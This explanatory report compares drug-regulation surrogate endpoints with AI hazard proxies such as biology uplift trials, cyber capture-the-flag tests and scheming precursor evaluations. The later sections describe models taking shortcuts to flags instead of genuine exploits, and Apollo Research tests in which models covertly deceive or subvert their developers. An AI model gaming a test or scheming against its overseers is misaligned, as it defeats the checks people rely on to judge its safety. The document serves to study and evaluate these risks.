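For most of its history, the FDA decided whether to trust a surrogate one drug at a time, in private discussions with each company. A 2016 law created a public programme that can qualify a surrogate for a stated context, after which any company may use it. According to the Institute for Progress, qualification requires a meta-analysis of randomised trials showing that treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the clinical outcome. The most advanced project, on bone mineral density in osteoporosis, took from 2013 until December 19, 2025 to succeed, even though the trials it needed had already measured density. Sodium fluoride raised bone density without preventing fractures, so even a qualified surrogate needs limits on the types of drug it covers.

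The same law required the FDA to publish a table of surrogates it considers acceptable. Most entries reflect past practice, and companies can still use them without going through qualification.

### Accelerated approval, step by step

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with HIV were dying before ordinary trials could finish. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company should discuss its surrogate and confirmatory trial with the FDA early in development. The FDA says companies should not use this pathway if no adequate confirmatory trial is feasible.

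The company then runs a trial to show that the drug improves the surrogate. This evidence must meet the same legal standard as evidence for any other drug. For instance, the trial of a cancer drug must show convincingly that it shrinks tumours, although it remains uncertain whether shrinking them helps patients. These trials also tend to be smaller or shorter than usual, so they may miss rare or delayed side effects.

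The confirmatory trial should normally be underway before approval. In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require this. That year, federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list three conditions for counting a trial as underway: a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and patients already enrolling. An early start matters because once patients can get the drug from their doctor, they have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. The FDA still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it granted elamipretide accelerated approval, based on knee strength, for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 Americans. It gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial.

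When the FDA approves the drug, it sets conditions for the confirmatory trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report progress about every 180 days, and the label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit. The trial usually measures a clinical endpoint in the same disease, though cancer trials often study patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

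If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the drug's approval to traditional approval. It may withdraw approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, if other evidence indicates that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company promotes it misleadingly. The company can appeal in writing and meet with the FDA commissioner or a delegate. Most companies withdraw the drug when asked. Three have contested withdrawal, and the process took 11 months for bevacizumab in breast cancer, 30 months for a drug to prevent premature birth, and 7 months for a myeloma drug. The myeloma drug was the only one handled under the faster procedure of 2022.

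The FDA doesn't always withdraw approval when a confirmatory trial fails. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, failed on the main outcome of its confirmatory trial, improving movement by 0.65 points more than placebo on a 34-point scale. The FDA still converted its accelerated approval to full approval for children who could walk, citing gains in measures such as the time to stand up, and extended accelerated approval to patients who could not walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping the drug, then allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk.

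### The 2026 draft on evidence of effectiveness

In June 2026 the FDA revised its broader advice on how companies prove that a drug works. In the revision, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency prefers a clinical endpoint "when feasible" and describes a surrogate as an alternative. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that this could signal a wider change in the agency's attitude to accelerated approval.

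A brief statement of preference is weak support for that reading, since the draft keeps both routes open to surrogates. Its larger change is to make one good trial plus "confirmatory evidence" the normal basis for approval, instead of two trials. This evidence can come from the drug's mechanism, early studies or related drugs, so it is different from a confirmatory trial. Arnold & Porter note that companies may want to ask the FDA how the one-trial standard applies when that trial measured only a surrogate. If such a trial were enough, companies would need less evidence that the drug improves the surrogate, and it would be as uncertain as before whether improving the surrogate helps patients.

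### Germany's numerical cut-offs

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses drugs that regulators have already approved. It advises on whether a drug is better than existing treatment, and its advice affects the price. It can therefore be strict without keeping the drug off the market.

IQWiG first asks whether the study that validated the surrogate is reliable. The criteria in IQWiG's *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011) include a recognised statistical method, a systematic collection of trials, a sufficiently narrow disease or stage of disease, and checks that the result is robust and applies more widely. If the study is reliable, the verdict depends on the correlation $r$ between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the clinical endpoint:

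- If the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for $r$ is at least 0.85, an effect on the surrogate counts as proof of a clinical effect.
- If the upper end is at most 0.7, the surrogate cannot stand in for the clinical endpoint.
- In all other cases, the drug must clear the surrogate threshold effect.

The trial-level $R^2$ is the square of $r$, so the two cut-offs correspond to $R^2$ values of about 0.72 and 0.49. Complete disappearance of breast cancer before surgery has an $R^2$ of 0.03, which could plausibly be as high as 0.25. It fails because even the higher value corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5, which is below the lower cut-off. Disease-free survival in early HER2-positive breast cancer has a high $R^2$ of 0.85, but the interval starts at 0.67. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, just below the upper cut-off, so this surrogate falls into the middle group.

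A drug in the middle group passes only if the whole confidence interval for its effect on the surrogate lies beyond the threshold. If the threshold is a hazard ratio of 0.67, a drug with a progression hazard ratio of 0.55 and an interval from 0.46 to 0.65 would pass. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.60 and an interval from 0.48 to 0.75 would not, even though its best estimate is below 0.67, because its interval extends above it.

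The rule is hard to satisfy because most validation studies include few trials. With ten trials and an observed correlation of 0.95, the usual confidence interval formula gives a lower limit of only about 0.80, which is too low for the top group. Twenty trials would give about 0.88. The rule helps exclude surrogates that look good by chance, as progression-free survival may have done in the first ten colorectal trials, but it also excludes good surrogates that have been studied in too few trials.

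### Reporting standards

Regulators and doctors can judge a surrogate only if the trial's report identifies it as one. In a 2010 review of published trials, la Cour and colleagues found that when the main outcome was a surrogate, only 57% of reports clearly stated this and only 35% discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

SPIRIT is the standard checklist for trial protocols, and CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of trial results. In 2024 an international group published an extension of each for trials whose primary endpoint is a surrogate. Researchers following SPIRIT-Surrogate state that the endpoint is a surrogate, name the outcome it replaces, justify the choice and cite the evidence that it is valid for the kind of treatment being tested. They also state whether participants will be told, before consenting, that the trial uses a surrogate. Researchers following CONSORT-Surrogate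 include much the same information in the final report and discuss what the result implies for the outcome that matters to patients.

These checklists set no standard for validity. A researcher can comply fully by reporting that nobody has validated the surrogate, but readers will at least know that it is unvalidated.

### How HIV viral load earned trust

When the FDA began granting accelerated approvals for HIV drugs, it relied on the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. Patients with higher counts lived longer, and the drugs raised the count. The Concorde trial then compared starting zidovudine, the first HIV drug, immediately with deferring it in 1,749 people who had no symptoms. The immediate group kept higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of the deferred group.

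By the mid-1990s, laboratories could measure viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. In a 1996 *Science* paper, Mellors and colleagues used stored blood from 180 infected men whom researchers had followed for more than ten years. Within five years, 8% of the men in the lowest quarter of viral load had developed AIDS, compared with 62% of those in the highest quarter. Viral load predicted AIDS better than the CD4 count did, though both had a strong individual-level association with the disease.

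The next question was whether lowering viral load with a drug helped patients. O'Brien and colleagues (1996) used data from a trial that compared early with later zidovudine treatment in American veterans. They estimated that a fall in viral load of at least 75% explained 59% of the drug's benefit, with a confidence interval from 13% to 112%. As with cholestyramine, the interval was too wide to show how much of the benefit the surrogate explained.

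In pooled data from many trials, the FDA and outside researchers found that larger falls in viral load were associated with less disease progression, regardless of the patients' starting viral load, CD4 count, earlier treatment or drug combination. After consulting its advisers in 1997, the FDA began to accept viral load for traditional approval. A company could win accelerated approval by showing that its drug suppressed the virus for 24 weeks, and traditional approval by showing suppression for 48 weeks.

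Even so, the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group called viral load an imperfect surrogate in 2000, after analysing 16 trials of early HIV drugs. Each tenfold reduction in viral load at 24 weeks was associated with about half the risk of AIDS or death. But pairs of treatments that differed by similar amounts in viral load did not consistently differ by similar amounts in AIDS and deaths.

Biology helped to justify trusting viral load anyway. HIV causes the disease, viral load measures how much of the virus is circulating, and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. The drugs' effects also became very large. Combinations of drugs pushed the virus below detectable levels, and U.S. deaths from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Later, the SMART trial randomly assigned 5,472 people to continuous treatment or to planned interruptions, which let the virus rebound. The interruptions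 more than doubled the risk of death or a serious opportunistic illness.

This record supports viral load as a surrogate for the benefits of drugs that attack the virus, but not as a measure of each drug's side effects. With other kinds of drugs, a surrogate can fail, as the CD4 count did in two trials reported in 2009. More than 5,800 people across the two trials received standard treatment with or without interleukin-2, an immune-system protein. Interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts but did not reduce illness or deaths.

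### Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

Regulators trust blood pressure as a surrogate because, as the FDA notes, a wide variety of drugs that lowered it also reduced strokes and heart disease. A new drug that lowers blood pressure will probably reduce them too, but you can't tell from blood pressure alone which of two drugs protects better. In the LIFE trial, losartan and atenolol lowered blood pressure almost equally, yet patients on losartan had about a quarter fewer strokes.

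LDL cholesterol is also a validated surrogate, and its best evidence comes from statins. Ezetimibe, which lowers LDL by a different mechanism, went on sale in 2002 because it lowered cholesterol. Twelve years later, a trial of 18,144 patients confirmed a small benefit. Over seven years, 32.7% of those taking it with a statin had a cardiovascular event, compared with 34.7% of those taking the statin alone. But torcetrapib also lowered LDL, and it harmed patients, so a surrogate's long record with other drugs cannot rule out harm from a new drug's other effects.

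### The statistical record

Few surrogates have evidence as strong as these. In 2015, Prasad and colleagues reviewed published analyses of whether treatment effects on cancer surrogates predicted effects on survival. Using cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.85, they graded 52% of 65 correlations as low, 25% as medium and 23% as high. An average across all cancer surrogates would mean little, because the strength of the correlation depends heavily on the disease, as the colorectal and breast cancer examples showed.

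Audits have also found weak or missing evidence for many surrogates in the FDA's own table. A 2020 audit led by the oncologist Bishal Gyawali, described by MDedge, found that the table's cancer surrogates were either untested or had proved weak when tested. Outside cancer, the Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the surrogate to patients' outcomes. Of the other 15, only 3 had consistently strong associations. A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be valid, but the FDA accepts many without the check it requires for qualification.

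Confirmatory trials provide another test, though the number of successes depends heavily on how success is defined. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, counted 278 accelerated approvals. The FDA had converted 50% to traditional approval, 12% had been withdrawn, and 38% were still pending. The researchers, who all worked for the drug company Amgen, treat conversion as confirmation of benefit and conclude that the programme has largely succeeded.

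Cancer drugs are often converted to regular approval without evidence that they help patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. The FDA had converted 63% of them, but only 43% had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. This is because the FDA often accepts a surrogate again as the evidence for conversion. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 19 relied on overall survival, 28 on progression-free survival or tumour shrinkage, and 1 followed a negative trial. In the American Association for Cancer Research report *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, Cliff argues that this evidence matters because, after conversion, the FDA loses much of its power to demand further trials or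 withdraw the drug.

A drug that fails to lengthen survival in such a trial may still work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug once their cancer progresses, which narrows the difference in survival. This is a reason to interpret a negative survival result carefully, but not a good reason to treat the surrogate as confirmed.

Withdrawals have become faster and more common. The FDA withdrew 6 cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* finds that 23 of the 31 withdrawals up to August 2025 involved drugs approved on trials without a comparison group. Those drugs stayed on the market for an average of five years. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 converted cancer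 approvals, finds that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, so a long delay is a warning sign that a drug may be less beneficial.

### Should regulators use surrogates more widely?

Supporters of wider use point first to patients who could not have waited. Merck says accelerated approval made its cancer drug pembrolizumab available about three years sooner. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access added about 76,000 years of life across 178,708 older Americans who received cancer drugs under the pathway between 2012 and 2020, an average of five months per patient.

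The gain was uneven, with three of the 90 approvals producing 68% of it. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it lengthened survival. Seventeen percent received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn, and this group overlaps with those who gained no survival benefit. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. Whether this supports wider use depends on whether the FDA could have identified the three big successes in advance. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees named a large effect on the surrogate as a predictor of success, which suggests that requiring a larger effect might have kept much of the benefit and avoided some of the cost.

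Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop. The Institute for Progress, which began a series in December 2025 on using surrogates to speed up drug development, cites a 2015 study of cancer drugs. The FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways too, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap, but long trials use up years of a patent, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

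Critics answer that faster trials are useful only if the surrogate predicts whether patients benefit. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had found that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. The drug cost $56,000 a year at first, Medicare restricted coverage, and its maker later withdrew it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues add that a safety board monitors incoming results for patients in a confirmatory trial, but not for patients who take the same drug on prescription.

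The Institute for Progress accepts much of this criticism. It wants more surrogates, but it also complains that the FDA examines new ones rigorously while rarely auditing old ones. It says this is because validation takes years and is expensive, and a company that paid for it would also be helping its competitors, since anyone can use a qualified surrogate.

Some critics want the FDA to use accelerated approval more. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a July 2026 report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses on the basis of surrogates. Accelerated approval would have required the companies to run confirmatory trials.

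## Do AI hazard proxies predict performance closer to real harm?

AI developers can't run the equivalent of a confirmatory trial for a hazard proxy, because that would require staging an attack to see whether a high-scoring model makes it deadlier, but they can check the proxy against an intermediate outcome. If people using a model that scores well on biology tests complete more laboratory work than people without it, the score has predicted an outcome closer to real harm than another test score would be.

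Checks of AI hazard proxies against laboratory trials are rare because the trials are slow and expensive. The largest so far cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues reported the results of that trial in February 2026. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Both groups could search the internet and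 watch videos. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

One of those models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If such scores predicted performance in the laboratory, the AI group should have had a large advantage.

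Together, the five tasks used low-risk materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave each volunteer a goal and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so volunteers had to find a procedure and choose the materials themselves. Scientists judged whether each sample met the target without knowing which group it came from.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates task by task:

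| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance ($p = 0.059$). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 volunteers who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%). However, volunteers dropped out after random assignment, so the regular attenders in the two groups may not have been alike.

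The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With only nine successes in total, one or two lucky volunteers could change the result. At the internet group's observed success rate, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on finished work, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

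Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome, but it uses far more of the trial's data.

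They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the steps and behind only at finishing the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so an early lead carries forward. A model that allows for the order of the steps put the probability that AI users got further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped novices start, which could matter a great deal to someone with more than eight weeks.

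### What experts had expected

Experts usually interpret a benchmark score before it informs a decision, and their interpretation could correct for a misleading test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the Active Site results before anyone had seen them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

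Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. But the virologists better predicted how much AI would help. Their medians imply a 1.3-fold improvement, closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than the twofold improvement implied by the superforecasters' medians. The virologists seem to have misjudged the difficulty of the work for a beginner more than the models' abilities, but the survey included only 17 of them, so this may be chance.

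### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang's study, which also appeared in February 2026, tested how well novices could solve difficult biology problems on a computer with AI. It used eight problem sets, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with AI and 10% without it. With AI, they beat the experts' average on both tests.

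The study's headline figure of 4.16 for the gain in accuracy, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Starting from an accuracy of 5%,

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.219, \qquad \frac{0.219}{1 + 0.219} \approx 0.18.$$

This agrees with the study's adjusted accuracies, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. That is still a large effect, and much larger than any in the laboratory trial. The clearest gain there, in growing cells, was a factor of about 1.8 on the odds scale.

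It is tempting to read the difference between the two studies as the amount by which computer tests overstate real danger. But the studies differ in almost everything except the AI:

| | Active Site trial | Zhang's study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices, some with experience of testing AI |
| Assignment | Random | Random for long coding and design tasks, alternating for the rest |
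| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions, design and coding at a computer |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours for one task |
| AI | Mid-2025 models without safety filters | Many of the same models, with their usual safeguards |
| Success | A physical sample passes a measurement | An answer matches the key |

Differences between participants may affect the results as much as differences between tasks. In Zhang's study, ten people without a scientific background answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the virology results depend heavily on how those ten worked. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to look at, although asking about pictures of a failing experiment is an obvious use of AI. A matched test would randomly assign one set of people to work with or without AI, give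 them all both the written problems and the laboratory work, and compare AI's effect on each.

Even in Zhang's study, novices did not benefit from much of the models' ability. On a molecular biology test, AI models working alone scored 49%, but novices using AI scored only 25%, less than the experts' 33%. Part of the gap between how well a model scores and what its users can complete in a laboratory therefore arises before laboratory work begins.

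One task in Zhang's study, a long virology design problem, showed no benefit from AI. Participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and Zhang suggests that AI's advantage on other tasks came partly from finding the right information, which the paper already supplied here. The result is shaky because a section of the instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to answer. But if the explanation is right, the size of the uplift depends on what the comparison group already has, and a test that withholds good sources will show more uplift than one that provides them.

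### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many people took the Active Site result as evidence of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a scientist learns at the bench and can't easily put into words. On this view, AI can tell a novice what to do but can't give them the skill to do it, and better models won't change that. The records of the DNA task seemed to support this view. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them finished.

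In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy institute RAND published a reanalysis that undermines this reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which the right ones were only a part, and had then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore classified people by what they actually used in their last attempt:

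| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to AI | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 56 people, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. Choosing the pieces and method is a computational problem that needs no manual skill, and the conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice about it. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended incorrect materials. The reanalysis shows that such errors could have stopped the other 27 people.

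By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the DNA task, compared with 18% in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who recognized bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the hands-on stage.

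The calculation also applies to only one of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 18% produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed the whole sequence, however good the DNA advice was. The calculation covers only people who had AI, so it explains why so few of them finished but doesn't directly explain why they did no better than the internet group. That group had to solve the same problem by searching, and requested the right materials about as often. The simplest explanation is that the models were no better than a search engine at this step, although AI users submitted their first requests sooner.

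A month earlier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by another group at SecureBio, had argued on general grounds that people overestimate the barrier of manual skill. It says that a beginner can learn routine techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. It also points out that thousands of students, including some still at school, learn the routine skills every year. The Active Site trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells in eight weeks, a much higher share than Hong and colleagues had expected. But only 12% produced the virus, and most students who learn such techniques have a teacher.

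If wrong advice was the volunteers' main obstacle, a model that answers more questions correctly would remove it, but such a model would add little if the main obstacle was manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the volunteers, and that they cope better with vague or badly worded requests. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, but they infer it from the quality of the advice, and no laboratory trial of this size has yet tested it. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, who had seen the trial's result but not the reanalysis, expected only a small change, with median forecasts of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Repeating such trials about twice a year, as METR proposes, would settle the question sooner.

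The reanalysis also suggests that a hazard proxy built from beginners' real questions might have predicted the trial's result much better than the existing tests did. A computer test can measure whether a model gives a beginner the right advice about a DNA plan. If manual skill had explained the result, no improvement to the test would have helped, because a computer test can't measure that. The existing tests missed the problem because experts wrote their questions in technical language, whereas the volunteers asked loosely worded questions and often couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

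### Other laboratory evidence

The other published laboratory trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had only ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Over three days, each tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a kind of work none of them had done before. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one person without it.

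If AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of five people with AI had succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about the internet group, describing one success on the first attempt and one more on the second but giving the total as three of five. Staff helped anyone who was stuck, so the success rates would have been lower for people working alone.

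Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on describing how people use AI. Their own observations show the value of such description. In an earlier version of the set-up, a model that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, which was another case of bad advice rather than poor manual skill. However, validating a proxy means comparing a predicted effect with a measured one, so description can't replace an estimate of the effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift stands out. But the Active Site trial shows that when a task is too hard, almost nobody completes it with AI either. Scoring each stage separately, as both studies did, is a better solution.

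The British government's AI Security Institute has come closer to linking a written test to laboratory results. In a study described in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus, and graders scored each plan out of ten. A score below five means that the plan lacks something essential. People using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan of people using the internet alone, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9, which is close to Zhang's result. The institute then had selected AI-written procedures tested in a laboratory, and they worked. This supports the scoring by showing that a plan graders call feasible can succeed in practice, but it doesn't show that the novice who wrote the plan could carry it out.

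UK AISI also mentions unpublished studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without figures for a comparison group, we can't tell from the first finding how much AI helped. The second is an individual-level association, which might arise because keen volunteers both ask more questions and work harder at the bench. In the Active Site trial, heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

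All of these studies tested beginners. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. According to METR's post, such trials would probably be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. A proxy could overstate how much AI helps novices but still understate how much it helps experts.

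### Cyber tests and real operations

In cybersecurity, the usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used 50 of these challenges. It describes success on them as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model could help in a real attack, because the challenges run on isolated systems with no one defending them.

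A model may capture a flag without breaking in. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces what six models did on several of these tests and separates genuine solutions from shortcuts. On the Cybench test, the models typically recovered 36% of the flags, and only 62% of those recoveries were genuine. The models got as far as exploiting a weakness in 89% of the genuine solutions but only 42% of the shortcuts. Ranking the tests by how many flags the models recovered was a poor guide to which ones demanded real skill.

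The word "necessary" is also doubtful. Beam's developers acknowledge that better software around the model would probably raise its scores. UK AISI raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points by spending two weeks improving only its instructions and tools. A determined attacker could make similar improvements, so a low score doesn't establish that a model can't help.

UK AISI has compared how models perform on short tasks and in a simulated attack. By late 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. The simulated attack took place on a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a real target, and had nine stages in full. Of the first three stages, models increasingly completed the easiest but seldom completed the other two.

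Success rates on single tasks can poorly predict success on a chain of them. Suppose an attack has nine independent stages, and a model gets one try at each, with the same chance of success every time. A model with a 50% chance at each stage would complete the whole attack about once in 500 tries. With a 90% chance it would succeed 39% of the time, and with a 95% chance, 63%. A test of single stages would therefore exaggerate the danger of the 50% model. It would also show a gain of only five percentage points between the 90% and 95% models, although the chance of a complete attack rises by more than half.

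Models have improved a great deal since those tests, as Astra's attack on a hardened browser showed, so current models may no longer fail at multi-stage attacks. But the developer also controlled that test. None of these comparisons matches a set of models' scores against what attackers achieved with the same models in real operations.

### Tests meant to give early warning

Some proxies are supposed to reveal a danger before it develops. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines two sets of tests by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. In May 2024, the company built "precursor" tests of two abilities that scheming seems to require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In December 2024, it published tests that put a model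 in a situation where its goal conflicted with its developers' and recorded whether it deceived or subverted them.

Apollo Research then ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, at three levels of difficulty. The precursor scores explained little of the variation in the scheming scores. The easy versions predicted scheming somewhat, but with the hard versions, higher precursor scores either had no relationship to scheming or went with lower scheming scores. The company also looked for pairs of cut-offs that could have served as an alarm, where no model below the first cut-off on the precursors scored above the second on scheming. It found some, but they were often nearly useless. One pair, for example, ruled out only scheming scores above 85%.

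Some of the failure came from the design of the tests. In one hard precursor task, the model had to write an email containing a particular word while a filter silently replaced that word. A model that did not check its output scored zero, however capable it was otherwise. Easier versions gave hints, which may be why they predicted better.

A more basic problem is that the precursor tests measured what models can do, while the scheming tests partly measured what models tend to do. Precursor scores rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.82), but the correlation between scheming scores and general ability was only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. A model that can scheme may not do so, and an ability test can't predict whether it will. This limits how well any precursor of this kind could perform. A test of whether a model can explain a laboratory procedure doesn't have this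 problem, because the intention comes from the person using the model.

Apollo Research calls the predictive power clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing the ability of interest directly where possible. It also describes the analysis as less rigorous than a full paper. Both sets of tests used artificial settings, so even a strong correlation would have linked one proxy to another, not to an intermediate outcome.

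### How strong the link is

The published laboratory evidence consists of two randomised comparisons, one with 153 people and one with ten. Both compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely between models, so neither shows whether models with higher scores give more uplift. To estimate a trial-level association, researchers would need many such comparisons with different models on the same tasks.

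The best-supported link is much narrower and comes from the DNA task, which people couldn't finish without a correct plan. The models often gave them a wrong one, and a computer test can check that step directly. UK AISI's laboratory checks also support proxies that score a specific plan instead of general knowledge. For broad tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, there is little evidence beyond the finding that models with expert-level scores probably gave novices modest help. The estimate of that help ranges from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times, and it applies to models from mid-2025.

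## Can proxy scores be validated by comparing many AI systems?

Too few uplift trials exist to show whether models with higher scores give people more help. Companies that sell AI products have far more data on a similar question, because they constantly change their products and can measure how each change affects both a test score and their users. In October 2026 Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, described how a company could treat each change as a clinical trial and use the results to decide when the test score alone is enough.

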